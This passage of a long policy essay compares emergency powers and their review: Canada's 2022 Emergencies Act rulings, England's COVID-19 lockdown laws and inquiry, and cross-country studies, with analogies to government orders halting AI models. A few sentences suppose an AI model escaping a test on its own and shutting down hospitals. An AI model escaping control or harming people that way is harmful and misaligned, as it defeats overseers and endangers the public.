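| Federal Court of Appeal | January 16, 2026 | No |
| Supreme Court | No hearing date yet | Undecided |

Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry and heard from many witnesses, including Trudeau and eight other ministers. He concluded reluctantly that the cabinet had met the threshold, because he thought better policing and better cooperation between governments could have prevented the crisis. He acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with him.

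Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed on both parts of the threshold. He found no national emergency, because the provinces were coping under ordinary law everywhere except Ottawa. He also found no threat to the security of Canada, which in this case required "serious violence" against people or property. He accepted that the blockades caused real economic harm but held that this harm did not count as violence.

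Mosley also found that some of the measures violated the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. The ban on gatherings covered people who had protested peacefully without disrupting anything. The bank order let police act on a belief that someone was involved, with no objective standard and no way for that person to contest it.

The government appealed, and three judges unanimously upheld the ruling. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) rejects the argument that making a bridge unusable is as violent as damaging it. The judges reasoned that this argument would let a government declare an emergency over any protest that blocked a railway or a pipeline. They found mostly speculation and vague reports in the government's explanation, apart from the weapons at Coutts, which police had seized under ordinary criminal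 law. The court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), adds that officials' execution of the bank order was improvised and confused.

On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The court's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) sets filing dates that run until May 2027, so the final decision will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

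### Why careful reviewers disagreed

Rouleau and the judges were doing different jobs, and he accepted that his opinion on the threshold would not bind the courts.

Courts also choose a standard of review, which is how closely they examine a decision. Under "correctness," judges decide the question for themselves. Under "reasonableness," they ask whether the official reasoned coherently and whether the facts and the law justified the result, even if they would have chosen differently. Both courts used the reasonableness standard, which usually favors the government. It did not help the government much here because the judges held that ministers deserve great deference on whether to declare an emergency once the threshold is met, but much less on whether it is met.

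The Attorney General of Canada (2024) complained that Mosley had "acted as though he were a first-instance decision maker." The complaint has some merit, because Mosley held that the definition allowed only one reasonable interpretation, and so in effect decided the question himself. But the appeal judges examined the cabinet's decision for themselves and reached the same result. If ministers could decide how strict their own threshold was, Canada's emergency law would again be close to the War Measures Act.

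Much of the dispute was over the definition of a security threat, which Parliament had borrowed from a law about when intelligence officers may investigate. The government argued that the same words should mean something broader when the cabinet is managing a crisis. The appeal judges replied that nine other federal statutes also borrow the definition, so reading it according to context could produce up to eleven meanings. They thought the cabinet should, if anything, face the stricter test, because it can ban gatherings and create crimes. Mosley, however, conceded that a definition written to restrain a spy agency may be a poor threshold for emergency powers. Had that definition not applied, he would have found that the government had shown a threat to security.

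Everyone agreed that CSIS's opinion did not bind the cabinet, and the agency's director, David Vigneault, personally supported the declaration. The dispute was over the rest of the evidence. Rouleau thought that this evidence, taken together, supported a reasonable belief that serious violence might follow. The judges wanted "compelling and credible information," and they criticized the cabinet for not waiting for a second threat assessment that its top civil servant had requested on February 14. In a memo to Trudeau, that official warned that the memo's conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge" and said that a detailed assessment was coming separately, but nobody wrote one.

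### Getting past cabinet secrecy

The courts nearly did not see that memo. The government at first withheld the cabinet's papers as confidential, then released censored minutes after one of the civil liberties groups asked the court to order disclosure. It also argued that the legal decision-maker was the governor general, acting on the cabinet's advice, so papers that only ministers had seen were irrelevant. The appeal judges called this "a fiction," because the governor general had never held a separate meeting to decide anything. If the argument had succeeded, the courts would have had little more than the orders, the government's published explanation and certificates of secrecy for everything else.

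The challengers got around the secrecy by asking Mosley to admit evidence from the inquiry, including the memo, the testimony of CSIS officials and an email from the head of the federal police. Rouleau had heard the same evidence and sided with the government, but because he made it public, others could use it to argue the opposite. Even so, ministers never gave the inquiry the legal advice they had relied on, so nobody outside the government could check how they had interpreted the threshold.

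This sequence would be valuable after an AI halt. The evaluation behind the June 2026 order stayed secret, and no American law required an inquiry that might have released part of it. A judge reviewing such an order would probably start with little evidence, as the Canadian courts nearly did.

The government's other complaint is that the courts engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight," as quoted in The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley had made this complaint easier to raise by writing that he had first leaned toward the government's side and might have agreed to use the Act if he had been at the cabinet table.

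The appeal judges answered that a judge in a minister's place could also make a mistake, and that only the facts and law at the time of the decision counted. Most of the facts that count against the government were available then. On February 14 the cabinet could already know what CSIS thought and that police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge. It could not know whether new blockades would appear, and the government is right that ministers should not have to wait for violence. But Parliament had required evidence of a particular kind of threat, which uncertainty about the future does not provide.

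Mosley's admission also shows that the verdicts are less contradictory than they look, because a decision can be understandable, even sensible, and still exceed what the law allows. Rouleau's finding is more persuasive as a judgment that ministers acted sensibly under pressure than as a reading of the statute, where the courts have the better argument.

### Ruling on an emergency that was over

The government tried to have the case dismissed as moot before the court reached these questions. A case is moot when the dispute has ended and a ruling would have no practical effect on it. Courts normally refuse to hear such cases because judges have limited time and their job is to settle real disputes. The challengers conceded that their case was moot because the government had revoked every measure they objected to.

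Canadian judges can still hear a moot case. Under *Borowski*, a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, they consider whether the two sides will still argue it properly, whether it is worth the court's time, and whether a decision would keep the court within its proper role. Mosley found that the sides were still opposed and had already assembled the evidence. He also thought that leaving the law unclear would have a "social cost," because a government could take similar measures again without guidance. Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024) reports that he also thought any use of the Act was important enough to need judicial review.

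The courts were right to rule after the emergency had ended, because the power expires after 30 days. The first challengers sued on February 17, three days after the declaration, and still could not get a ruling before the emergency ended. If judges dismissed every such case as moot, a government could avoid review by keeping its emergencies short. American federal courts have less freedom to hear such cases because the Constitution limits them to live disputes, although they make an exception for wrongs that are likely to recur but end too soon for a ruling. The customer who sued over the June 2026 order dropped the case when the controls ended, so no judge had to decide whether the exception applied.

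Court review also requires someone who is entitled to sue. Mosley granted standing to two protesters whose banks had frozen their accounts, and he let the civil liberties groups proceed in the public interest. He denied standing to a nurse and her organization, partly because no bank had frozen their accounts. The groups matter because individuals have little reason to spend years in court over an account frozen for about a week.

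### What a finding of illegality achieved

The protesters received no money from the rulings, because anyone who wants damages has to bring a separate lawsuit. Under the Act, a minister also awards reasonable compensation for losses caused by emergency measures, whether or not the measures were lawful. A claimant who accepts compensation must give up the right to sue the government over the same events. That is sensible for a tow-truck company with an unpaid bill, but less attractive to someone who wants a court to declare that the government violated their rights.

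The main achievement so far is a precedent. Unless the Supreme Court changes it, a cabinet that cites violence against people as grounds for an emergency must have solid evidence that someone threatened or caused at least bodily harm, and it cannot treat purely economic damage as violence. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by the legal scholar Paul Daly, suggests that officials may now have to look for more information before they act, or have its absence count against them. Daly assisted one of the challengers, but the appeal judges' treatment of the missing threat assessment supports his interpretation. A minister using a similar law to halt an AI model would be unwise to ignore a testing institute that saw no danger, unless the minister had better evidence from elsewhere.

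Daly also finds it remarkable that four judges ruled against the government, given how often courts have deferred in emergencies, though he acknowledges that this emergency was long over. Nobody had to worry that a ruling in 2024 would bring the trucks back. A court asked to restore a suspended AI model while the alleged danger continued would be under much more pressure to side with the minister.

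The rulings have not changed the statute. The appeal judges left Parliament to decide whether the definition should cover economic harm. The borrowed definition was still in the Act when they ruled, although Rouleau had recommended removing it. *Thresholds, Powers, and Accountability in the Emergencies Act* likewise proposes writing a definition into the Act itself. The FRONTIER Act and Lieu's AI bill avoid this problem by defining their own triggers.

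It is harder to tell whether governments will behave differently. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association expects them to, and one of its directors said that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break, in exigent circumstances," according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). A convoy spokesperson told Global News that the ruling was a "hollow victory." The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised that his party would make sure no government could use the Act "to silence political opposition," MeadowlakeNOW reports. No cabinet has used the Act since 2022, but none had used it in the 34 years before that either, so this is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Trudeau left office ten months before the appeal ruling, so it came too late to hurt him politically.

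The declaration failed in court despite the Commons vote. In the *Prize Cases*, Justice Grier was prepared to treat Congress's later approval of Lincoln's blockade as if it had been given in advance. But Congress had approved the blockade by passing a law, whereas the Commons had passed a motion that only kept the declaration in force. Parliament would have needed a new statute to make the declaration lawful after the fact, and that statute would have had to comply with the Charter.

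A Canadian government facing an AI emergency might find the Act awkward to use. An attack by a hostile state using AI could count as sabotage, which is part of the security definition. If a model escaped on its own and shut down hospitals, there would be no political aim and perhaps no saboteur, so ministers would probably have to call it an "accident," one of the causes the Act lists for a separate "public welfare emergency." They could then make orders about the "requisition, use or disposition of property," but would have to argue that this covers switching off a model. Like Lutnick in June 2026, they would be stretching a law not written for AI, but they would have to defend doing so in Parliament within days and at an inquiry within a year.

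## Britain's COVID-19 laws and the inquiry that followed

Like Canada, Britain has an emergency law that requires ministers to return to Parliament within days. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers chose instead to lock England down under an older public health statute with much looser controls on ministers. The courts upheld that choice when the businessman Simon Dolan challenged it. In November 2025 a public inquiry found that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier.

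### Three laws to choose from

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* report, ministers in early 2020 could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, or ask Parliament for a new law, which became the Coronavirus Act 2020.

| | 2004 Act | 1984 Act | Coronavirus Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can ministers make rules? | In an emergency, if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate | When infection or contamination threatens public health | As each section of the Act allows |
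| When does Parliament approve? | Within seven days | Within 28 days, not counting recesses, if ministers consider the rules urgent | Parliament passed the Act itself in March 2020 |
| How long do the powers or rules last? | 30 days, unless ministers make the rules again | As long as the rules specify | Two years for most sections |
| Part in the first lockdown | None | Legal basis for the order to stay at home | Support measures, but no lockdown power |

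Under the 1984 Act, Parliament normally approves draft rules before they become law. In urgent cases, ministers can sign the rules first and seek approval later, under what Parliament calls the "made affirmative" procedure. This is a form of ratification, and the rules end if Parliament refuses to approve them. Members cannot amend these rules, though they can amend regulations made under the 2004 Act.

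Ministers settled on a new bill at late-February meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Officials doubted that COVID-19 would meet the 2004 Act's test of urgency, because they expected the peak to be about eight weeks away, which left enough time to pass a bill. If a court agreed that there had been time to legislate, it could strike down emergency regulations made under the Act. Officials also warned of "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny," and a briefing for Prime Minister Boris Johnson said that using such extreme powers would "signal lack of grip."

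Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, later told the Inquiry that the 2004 Act covered only "unforeseen" events and that regulations made under it lasted only 30 days. Neither reason is convincing. The Act does not require an emergency to be unforeseen, and its explanatory notes give an epidemic as an example. Ministers could have remade the regulations every 30 days, as long as Parliament kept approving them.

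A better argument for the public health route was that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, and the 2004 Act would have let ministers in London decide for all of them. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, told the Inquiry that this would have weakened each government's accountability to its own voters. Johnson came to regret that the four nations' rules differed, which confused people.

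The strongest argument for a new bill was that Parliament could examine the powers before anyone used them. But the bill left out the most important power, to impose a lockdown, so ministers did that under the 1984 Act without a prior vote. The 2004 Act had the tightest controls of the three laws, which was part of the reason ministers avoided it. Under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, American officials could similarly avoid the Act's controls by using the export statute.

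### From a broadcast to a law

Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, seven weeks after WHO declared an international emergency. They had planned for the bill to spend nine days in Parliament, but it passed in three sitting days and became law on March 25. Among many other things, it let retired nurses return to work quickly and let the authorities detain people who might be infectious. It also included powers over events and gatherings, but no power to order the whole population to stay at home.

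Johnson gave that order on television on the evening of March 23. He listed four reasons for leaving home: shopping for necessities, one form of exercise a day, medical or care needs, and essential travel to work. The regulations came into force on March 26, so for three days no regulation required people in England to stay at home as he had ordered.

The law was also looser than the broadcast. It let people go out with any "reasonable excuse" and set no limit on exercise in England. In April the attorney general, Suella Braverman, warned colleagues that the official guidance was stricter than the law and risked misleading the public.

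Parliament had begun an early Easter break by the time the regulations took effect. The House of Commons approved them 39 days later, on May 4, without a recorded vote. The approval still mattered because members could have ended the lockdown that day. But people had already missed funerals and closed their businesses, and rejecting the regulations could not have undone those losses.

### Rules that Parliament had not seen

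By March 3, 2022, ministers had laid 582 COVID-19 instruments (sets of regulations or orders) before Parliament, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* (2022). Sixty-six took effect before Parliament had received them. Only 27 of the 582 used powers in the Coronavirus Act.

Parliament had to approve 118 of the instruments after ministers signed them, including 100 made under the 1984 Act. It approved 44 in draft. Most of the rest, 417, remained law unless either House voted to annul them within 40 days. Many of these dealt with minor matters, so the total overstates how much of national life ministers governed this way.

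Some haste was unavoidable in March 2020, but it is harder to defend for later rules. The government recommended face coverings on May 11, then used the urgent procedure to make them compulsory on public transport on June 15. Ministers used the procedure again in September to impose a legal duty to self-isolate, which people had been discussing for months. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that governments had not applied the test of urgency consistently.

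Speed also produced mistakes. In September 2020, ministers laid new rules for the North East of England and had to correct typographical errors in them 17 hours later. Police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it came into force. Prosecutors sometimes charged people under versions of the law that ministers had already replaced, and a vote in Parliament weeks later does little to repair that injustice.

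One set of self-isolation rules lapsed around the start of 2022 because officials forgot to schedule the vote to approve them. The safeguard worked as Parliament had designed it, ending rules that lacked approval, but ministers used the same urgent powers to make replacement rules.

By September 2020 many MPs had lost patience. Fox (2020) explained in *Building on the Brady amendment* that ministers had laid much of the summer's lockdown law while Parliament was away. The amendment, from the senior Conservative Graham Brady, would have required a vote before new national restrictions took effect. The Speaker did not allow a vote on it, but Hancock promised to hold votes in advance on significant national measures "wherever possible." The Commons voted on the second national lockdown on November 4, the day before it began. For the third, in January 2021, ministers again sought approval after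 the restrictions took effect, though only hours later.

### What the six-monthly votes could change

Under the Coronavirus Act, the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary sections in force. If MPs had voted no, ministers would have had to end those sections within 21 days. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed to keep them again in October 2021 without a recorded vote.

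These debates became the main occasion for arguing about lockdown, but a "no" vote would have left the lockdown rules in place because they came from the 1984 Act. MPs also could not remove individual sections, so a member who objected to the detention powers had to vote against the emergency registration of nurses as well. Parliament had given ministers, but not itself, the power to switch sections on and off individually.

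Alexandra Sinclair pointed out in 2020 that the new law also let ministers delay the vote if Parliament was in recess when the six months ran out. They could wait until after it returned. The 2004 Act, by contrast, provides for recalling Parliament.

So parliament did vote, but not on the law ministers had used to impose the restrictions. If a future AI statute gives parliament a regular vote, the vote should cover any restriction on the model in question, whichever law the minister used to impose it.

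### The Dolan case

Simon Dolan argued that the 1984 Act allowed ministers to restrict infected people or particular places, but not to confine a healthy nation. He also argued that the lockdown was irrational and violated human rights. In July 2020, the High Court refused to let the case proceed, and he appealed.

The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge that December in *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The first lockdown rules had ended months earlier, so most of the case was moot. The judges still ruled on whether ministers had the power to impose the lockdown, because ministers were still making rules under the 1984 Act. They held that the Act's words were wide enough for a national lockdown and that Parliament had meant them to cover a serious epidemic. Parliament's conduct supports this reading, since in the week of the lockdown it gave ministers in Scotland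 and Northern Ireland the same powers that the Act already gave ministers in England and Wales.

The judges gave ministers a great deal of room to decide whether the lockdown was reasonable. They thought that weighing lives against liberty and livelihoods was a political judgment, for which the government answered to Parliament. This division of labor is sensible if Parliament can do its part. But the check the judges relied on came late in this case, because Parliament did not vote until the lockdown was almost six weeks old.

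Canada's courts were much less deferential over the 2022 convoy, and the wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Canadian judges had to apply a definition that included "serious violence", while the 1984 Act mainly requires a threat to public health, which undeniably existed. But British ministers did not win every case. In March 2021 a Scottish judge ruled the blanket closure of churches in Scotland unlawful because the government had not shown that less severe restrictions would fail.

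### An inquiry with the power to demand evidence

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry formally began on June 28, 2022, more than two years after the first lockdown, according to its *Financial Report to 31 December 2025* (2026). Its chair is Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, she can compel witnesses to testify and organizations to hand over documents, but she cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Her recommendations are not binding, so the government can accept or reject them, as the legal blog obiterj (2025) notes.

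The power to compel evidence proved important in 2023, when the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages and notebooks to Hallett. It argued that much of the material was irrelevant, but the High Court held that the chair was entitled to see it and decide for herself what was relevant. The judges in Dolan had no comparable record of how ministers reached their decisions.

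In her report on political decisions, published on November 20, 2025, Hallett judged the response of all four governments to be "too little, too late." The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that ministers failed to act in time on signs that the virus was spreading. It adds that if the advisory restrictions of March 16, 2020 had begun sooner, a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Hallett found that the lockdown was unavoidable by the time it came, and that it should have come a week earlier. She rejected the argument that the governments were wrong to lock down at all.

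She also found that the UK government repeated the mistake that autumn by imposing weak restrictions in England despite warnings. Johnson often sidelined his cabinet, and the culture at the center of his government was "toxic and chaotic." The Inquiry could compare four governments facing the same virus, which gave it evidence that a single court case could not provide. For example, Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown at the time, while England did not.

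### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The report's best-known claim is that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020, a 48 percent reduction. The effect is so large because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, so locking down a week earlier means starting from a quarter as many.

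The figure comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a simulation of the virus in homes, care homes and hospitals to data from England, then ran it again with earlier restrictions. First-wave deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600. The range around the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the model was compatible with roughly 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved. Separately, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimated that 34,000 lives would have been saved by June 1 and that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

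Britain's statistics regulator objected to the Inquiry's summary, which said that modeling "has established" the reduction. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, called this overconfident and potentially misleading. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College scientist who gave the Inquiry the figure, that the simulation started both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier, whereas the summary credited the whole reduction to the lockdown.

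In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but said that the point about voluntary measures "does not change the position." He is only partly right. The finding that ministers should have acted sooner still stands, because it rests on much more evidence than one model. But the 23,000 figure cannot show what compulsion alone would have achieved, which is what matters most to people who doubt that governments needed to compel anyone.

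Others rejected the estimate. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had treated speculative modeling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. UnHerd (2025) cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average, and called a reduction of almost half "simply not credible." An average over many countries can't establish how many deaths a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented in England in March 2020, when infections were doubling every few days, but it is a reason to distrust any precise number. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, accused the Inquiry of "coverups and rewriting history," as BBC News reported, though he had declined the Inquiry's offer to respond before publication.

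### Two recommendations on emergency law

Hallett wanted Parliament to normally approve wide-ranging emergency rules under public health law before they took effect. If ministers had to act first, the rules should expire, typically within two months, and ministers should report to Parliament every two months on how they were using the powers. The report also called for a debate and vote within 21 days of urgent rules taking effect.

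Her other main proposal was to review the 2004 Act for use as a bridge. Ministers would use it for the first weeks of an emergency, with early and frequent votes in Parliament, while members gave a dedicated bill proper attention. In 2020 this might have spared Parliament from having to pass the Coronavirus Act in three days. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) also published a report in which an independent commission on public health emergency powers rejected the 2004 Act as a generally suitable tool for health emergencies. Using the Act as a short bridge would still fit the purpose Parliament designed it for.

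The UK Government (2026) responded in March and agreed to examine the 2004 Act as part of a review due by March 2027. It gave no clear answer on advance approval. It called sunset clauses and reporting duties useful but said the government of the day would choose the parliamentary procedure "on a case-by-case basis," depending on the emergency. That leaves the decision with ministers, whose overuse of the urgent procedure had prompted the recommendation. This would matter for AI because Alex Sobel's proposed shutdown power would also depend on regulations.

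### Who can condemn a delay

Dolan's case was about whether ministers had done too much. A claim that they had acted too late would have been harder to bring, because a claimant in judicial review normally has to identify a decision that broke the law or a legal duty that the government failed to perform, and no statute required a lockdown by March 16. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it let hospitals discharge patients into care homes without adequate precautions. But the ruling concerned particular policies that did not account for the risk from patients without symptoms, not the general slowness of the response.

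If only courts review these decisions, a minister who halts an AI model risks losing a lawsuit, while one who waits faces very little legal risk. An inquiry can correct this imbalance by examining what ministers knew each day and what they could have done about it. After an AI disaster, it could investigate why nobody restricted a model whose dangers a testing institute had already reported.

Hallett's inquiry risks judging ministers with hindsight. She knew how the first wave had ended, while ministers in mid-March did not know how long people would tolerate confinement or how many were already infected. This objection is fair for January, when information was poor. It is weaker for the last week before the lockdown, because by March 13 it was clear that cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. It hardly applies to the autumn, when ministers had been through one wave and advisers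 were warning them about the next.

Another objection to the Inquiry is its cost. It had spent £204 million by the end of 2025, and government departments had spent another £111 million responding to it by September 2025, according to Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Covid-19 Inquiry*. This is a lot to spend on advice that ministers may reject. A badly run pandemic costs far more, so the spending could be justified if the advice improves the next response, but nobody will know whether it does until there is another pandemic.

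The inquiry's delay did more damage. Its report on political decisions came out five years and eight months after the first lockdown. By then Johnson had resigned, voters had removed his party from government, and different ministers had to answer recommendations about a crisis they had not managed. The Inquiry published its fifth report in July 2026 and will publish more until 2027. By contrast, Canada's law required a report on the convoy emergency within a year, and Justice Rouleau delivered one.

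Rouleau's subject was much smaller, and a pandemic probably needs a longer investigation. But a year is long enough to find out who knew what before a decision and when they acted on it. An AI law could require a first report on those questions within a year and leave the wider lessons for later. After five years, the model that caused the emergency would be obsolete, and the officials who waited too long might be making decisions about its successors.

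## How the cases compare, and what cross-country studies find

Hallett's findings on the first lockdown came years too late to change it, whereas a vote or ruling made while a measure is in force can end it. The table lists twelve of the decisions described so far, roughly in order of how soon someone other than the responsible officials could have stopped them. It leaves out WHO's declarations, which bind nobody, and the AI shutdown bills, which no official has used.

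| Decision | Time to take effect | Authority | First outside check that could stop it | In force by then? | What the check changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 13 days | New law | Congress, beforehand | Not yet | Forced a second bill |
| British steel law, 2025 | 1 day | New law | Parliament, beforehand | Not yet | Nothing in the text |
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | 30 days | 2015 resolution | Security Council, 8 days beforehand | Not yet | Nothing |
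| Credit Suisse guarantees, 2023 | Same day | Emergency ordinance and budget law | Six-member committee, same day | Not yet | Nothing |
| South Korean martial law, 2024 | Half an hour | Constitution | National Assembly, after 2 hours | Yes | Ended it |
| Canadian emergency, 2022 | At once | 1988 emergency law | House of Commons, after 7 days | Yes | Nothing |
| US border emergency, 2019 | At once | 1976 emergency law | Congress, after 27 days, subject to veto | Yes | Nothing |
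| First lockdown in England, 2020 | 3 days | 1984 health law | House of Commons, after 39 days | Yes | Nothing |
| Lincoln's larger army, 1861 | At once | None clear | Congress, after 95 days | Yes | Made it lawful |
| Swiss COVID-19 Act, 2020 | 1 day | Urgent law | Voters, after 8½ months | Yes | Nothing |
| Credit Suisse bond write-off, 2023 | Same day | Banking law and emergency ordinance | Court, after 2½ years | Already carried out | Revoked the order, appeal pending |
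| US order on two AI models, 2026 | Same day | 2018 export law | None in 18 days | It ended first | Nothing |

For the bank rescue and the steel law, the time runs from proposal to enactment, and the check is the legislature's vote. The Swiss parliament had already passed the COVID-19 Act, so the check there is the first popular vote.

Officials could act quickly without prior authority. Lincoln had the weakest legal basis in the table and acted at once, and British ministers without a suitable law got one in a day. Prior authority mattered more afterward, because the existing law often set the date of the first check on the action. That date had little to do with how severely the measure restricted people. Canadian ministers had to go to Parliament within seven sitting days over some frozen accounts and a ban on certain protests, while ministers in London could confine all of England for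 39 days before the Commons voted. The export law behind the AI order required no vote.

Legislators or voters decided on six of the measures while they were in force, and approved four of them. Congress voted to end the border emergency, but the president's veto kept it in force. Only South Korea's National Assembly stopped a measure, and it did not need the president's consent. The House of Representatives also rejected the first bank rescue bill, but the program did not exist yet.

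The table covers a dozen well-known cases, most of them famous because people fought over them. An emergency measure that nobody disputed would not be in it, so the proportions mean little. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by collecting data on hundreds of emergencies from many countries.

### What constitutions allow and what governments do

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a book chapter, reports that about 90 percent of national constitutions have rules for emergencies and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. In an earlier article with the same title, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2018) built an index of these rules from six elements. Three concern how hard it is to declare an emergency: who may do it, who must agree and on what grounds. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as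 dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, or seizing property and censoring the press.

In natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, across up to 122 countries, more people died for a given number affected where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, especially the power to suspend rights. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused more deaths, the effect should be larger when governments could use them. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out such a difference, but countries that write such constitutions probably also differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier.

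Governments also break their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and identified 115 (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies over domestic events, violations were also more common in recessions and in countries whose constitutions list more grounds for an emergency.

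Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because a procedure with more steps gives a government more ways to break it, so the result is not clear evidence against approval votes. Violations were also more common where the list of permitted grounds was longer. That is harder to explain, because a longer list should make a declaration easier to justify. So a drafter who gives an AI shutdown law a broad trigger cannot count on officials to stay within it.

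### Whether emergencies weaken democracies

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. They measured erosion with ratings that the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) compiles from the assessments of thousands of country experts. They summarized an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), where the figure was 59 percent after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. That version included only 54 episodes of decline, which may help explain why the estimate changed so much.

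Countries that declare emergencies may differ from the rest to begin with, so the higher risk does not prove that emergencies cause decline. Turkey declared one in 2016 after a failed coup, and the coup attempt would have strained its democracy under any law. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how the government had already been tightening control over judges and the media for years. A leader who is already dismantling checks has an extra reason to declare an emergency, so the decline may begin before the declaration. Researchers can adjust for a country's income but not for its leader's intentions. Fragile democracies probably also have more of the riots and coups that can lead to emergencies.

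Natural disasters offer a partial way around the problem, since leaders don't choose when they happen. *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz's study of consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, linked decline to emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not to natural disasters. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) used data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found short-lived gains in free expression and civil society after disasters. It also separated emergencies by cause. Declarations over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with weaker democratic institutions, declarations over terrorism had no effect, and those over natural disasters were mostly associated with stronger institutions.

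Declaring an emergency therefore does not seem harmful in itself. Either the underlying conflict does the damage, or leaders use emergency powers differently when they have opponents to target. AI emergencies could resemble either natural disasters or political turmoil. A model escaping from a test is a bit like an earthquake, because nobody wanted it to happen. An order against a company already in a dispute with the government is closer to political turmoil and deserves more suspicion.

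The Israel Democracy Institute examined South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, and concluded that emergencies sped up democratic decline there. It chose countries that had already declined, so its study cannot show how often emergencies do no harm, and it acknowledges that many democracies have come through them intact. However, the study also covers powers that work like emergency powers under another name, which studies of declared emergencies miss. Those studies would also miss the June 2026 order, and only three of the twelve decisions in the table (the Canadian, South Korean and border cases) began with a formal declaration of emergency or martial law.

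### What the pandemic added

COVID-19 let researchers compare how countries responded to nearly the same emergency. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020 for seven types of violation, including discrimination, police violence, restrictions on the press and measures without an end date. A lockdown counted only if it was, for example, indefinite or discriminatory. Just 14 countries had no violations, and 51 imposed emergency measures without a time limit.

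Leaders often said that such steps saved lives. Edgell and colleagues found no overall link between violations and reported COVID-19 deaths after accounting for factors such as the population's age and health spending. Countries with more violations tended to report more deaths in the summer but fewer in the autumn. Edgell and colleagues warn that some governments hid deaths, especially where the press was not free to report them. Their findings cannot prove that the violations were useless, but they do not support leaders' claims that the violations were necessary.

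*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports that over the first fifteen months of the pandemic, the average score for violations fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of countries without any violations doubled from 17 to 34. The pandemic did not set off the feared wave of democratic collapse in its first two years. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, a review of the research, concludes that the pandemic made existing weaknesses worse but did not drive the global decline in democracy in 2020 and 2021.

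A study of treaty law gives more direct evidence that the countries differed. Under a UN human rights treaty, governments may suspend some rights in an emergency if they formally notify the UN. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) covers 139 countries and finds that the odds of giving notice were nearly four times as high for states at high risk of democratic backsliding. Among these high-risk states, those that gave notice were less likely to adopt discriminatory policies and more likely to set time limits, which the procedure requires. A simple comparison of all the countries would still make giving notice look dangerous, because high-risk states were more likely to do it. The study identifies backsliding from governments' conduct during the pandemic, so it can't show what they were like beforehand. Still, it suggests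 that openly declaring an emergency may be safer than taking emergency action under ordinary law.

### Three claims about consent

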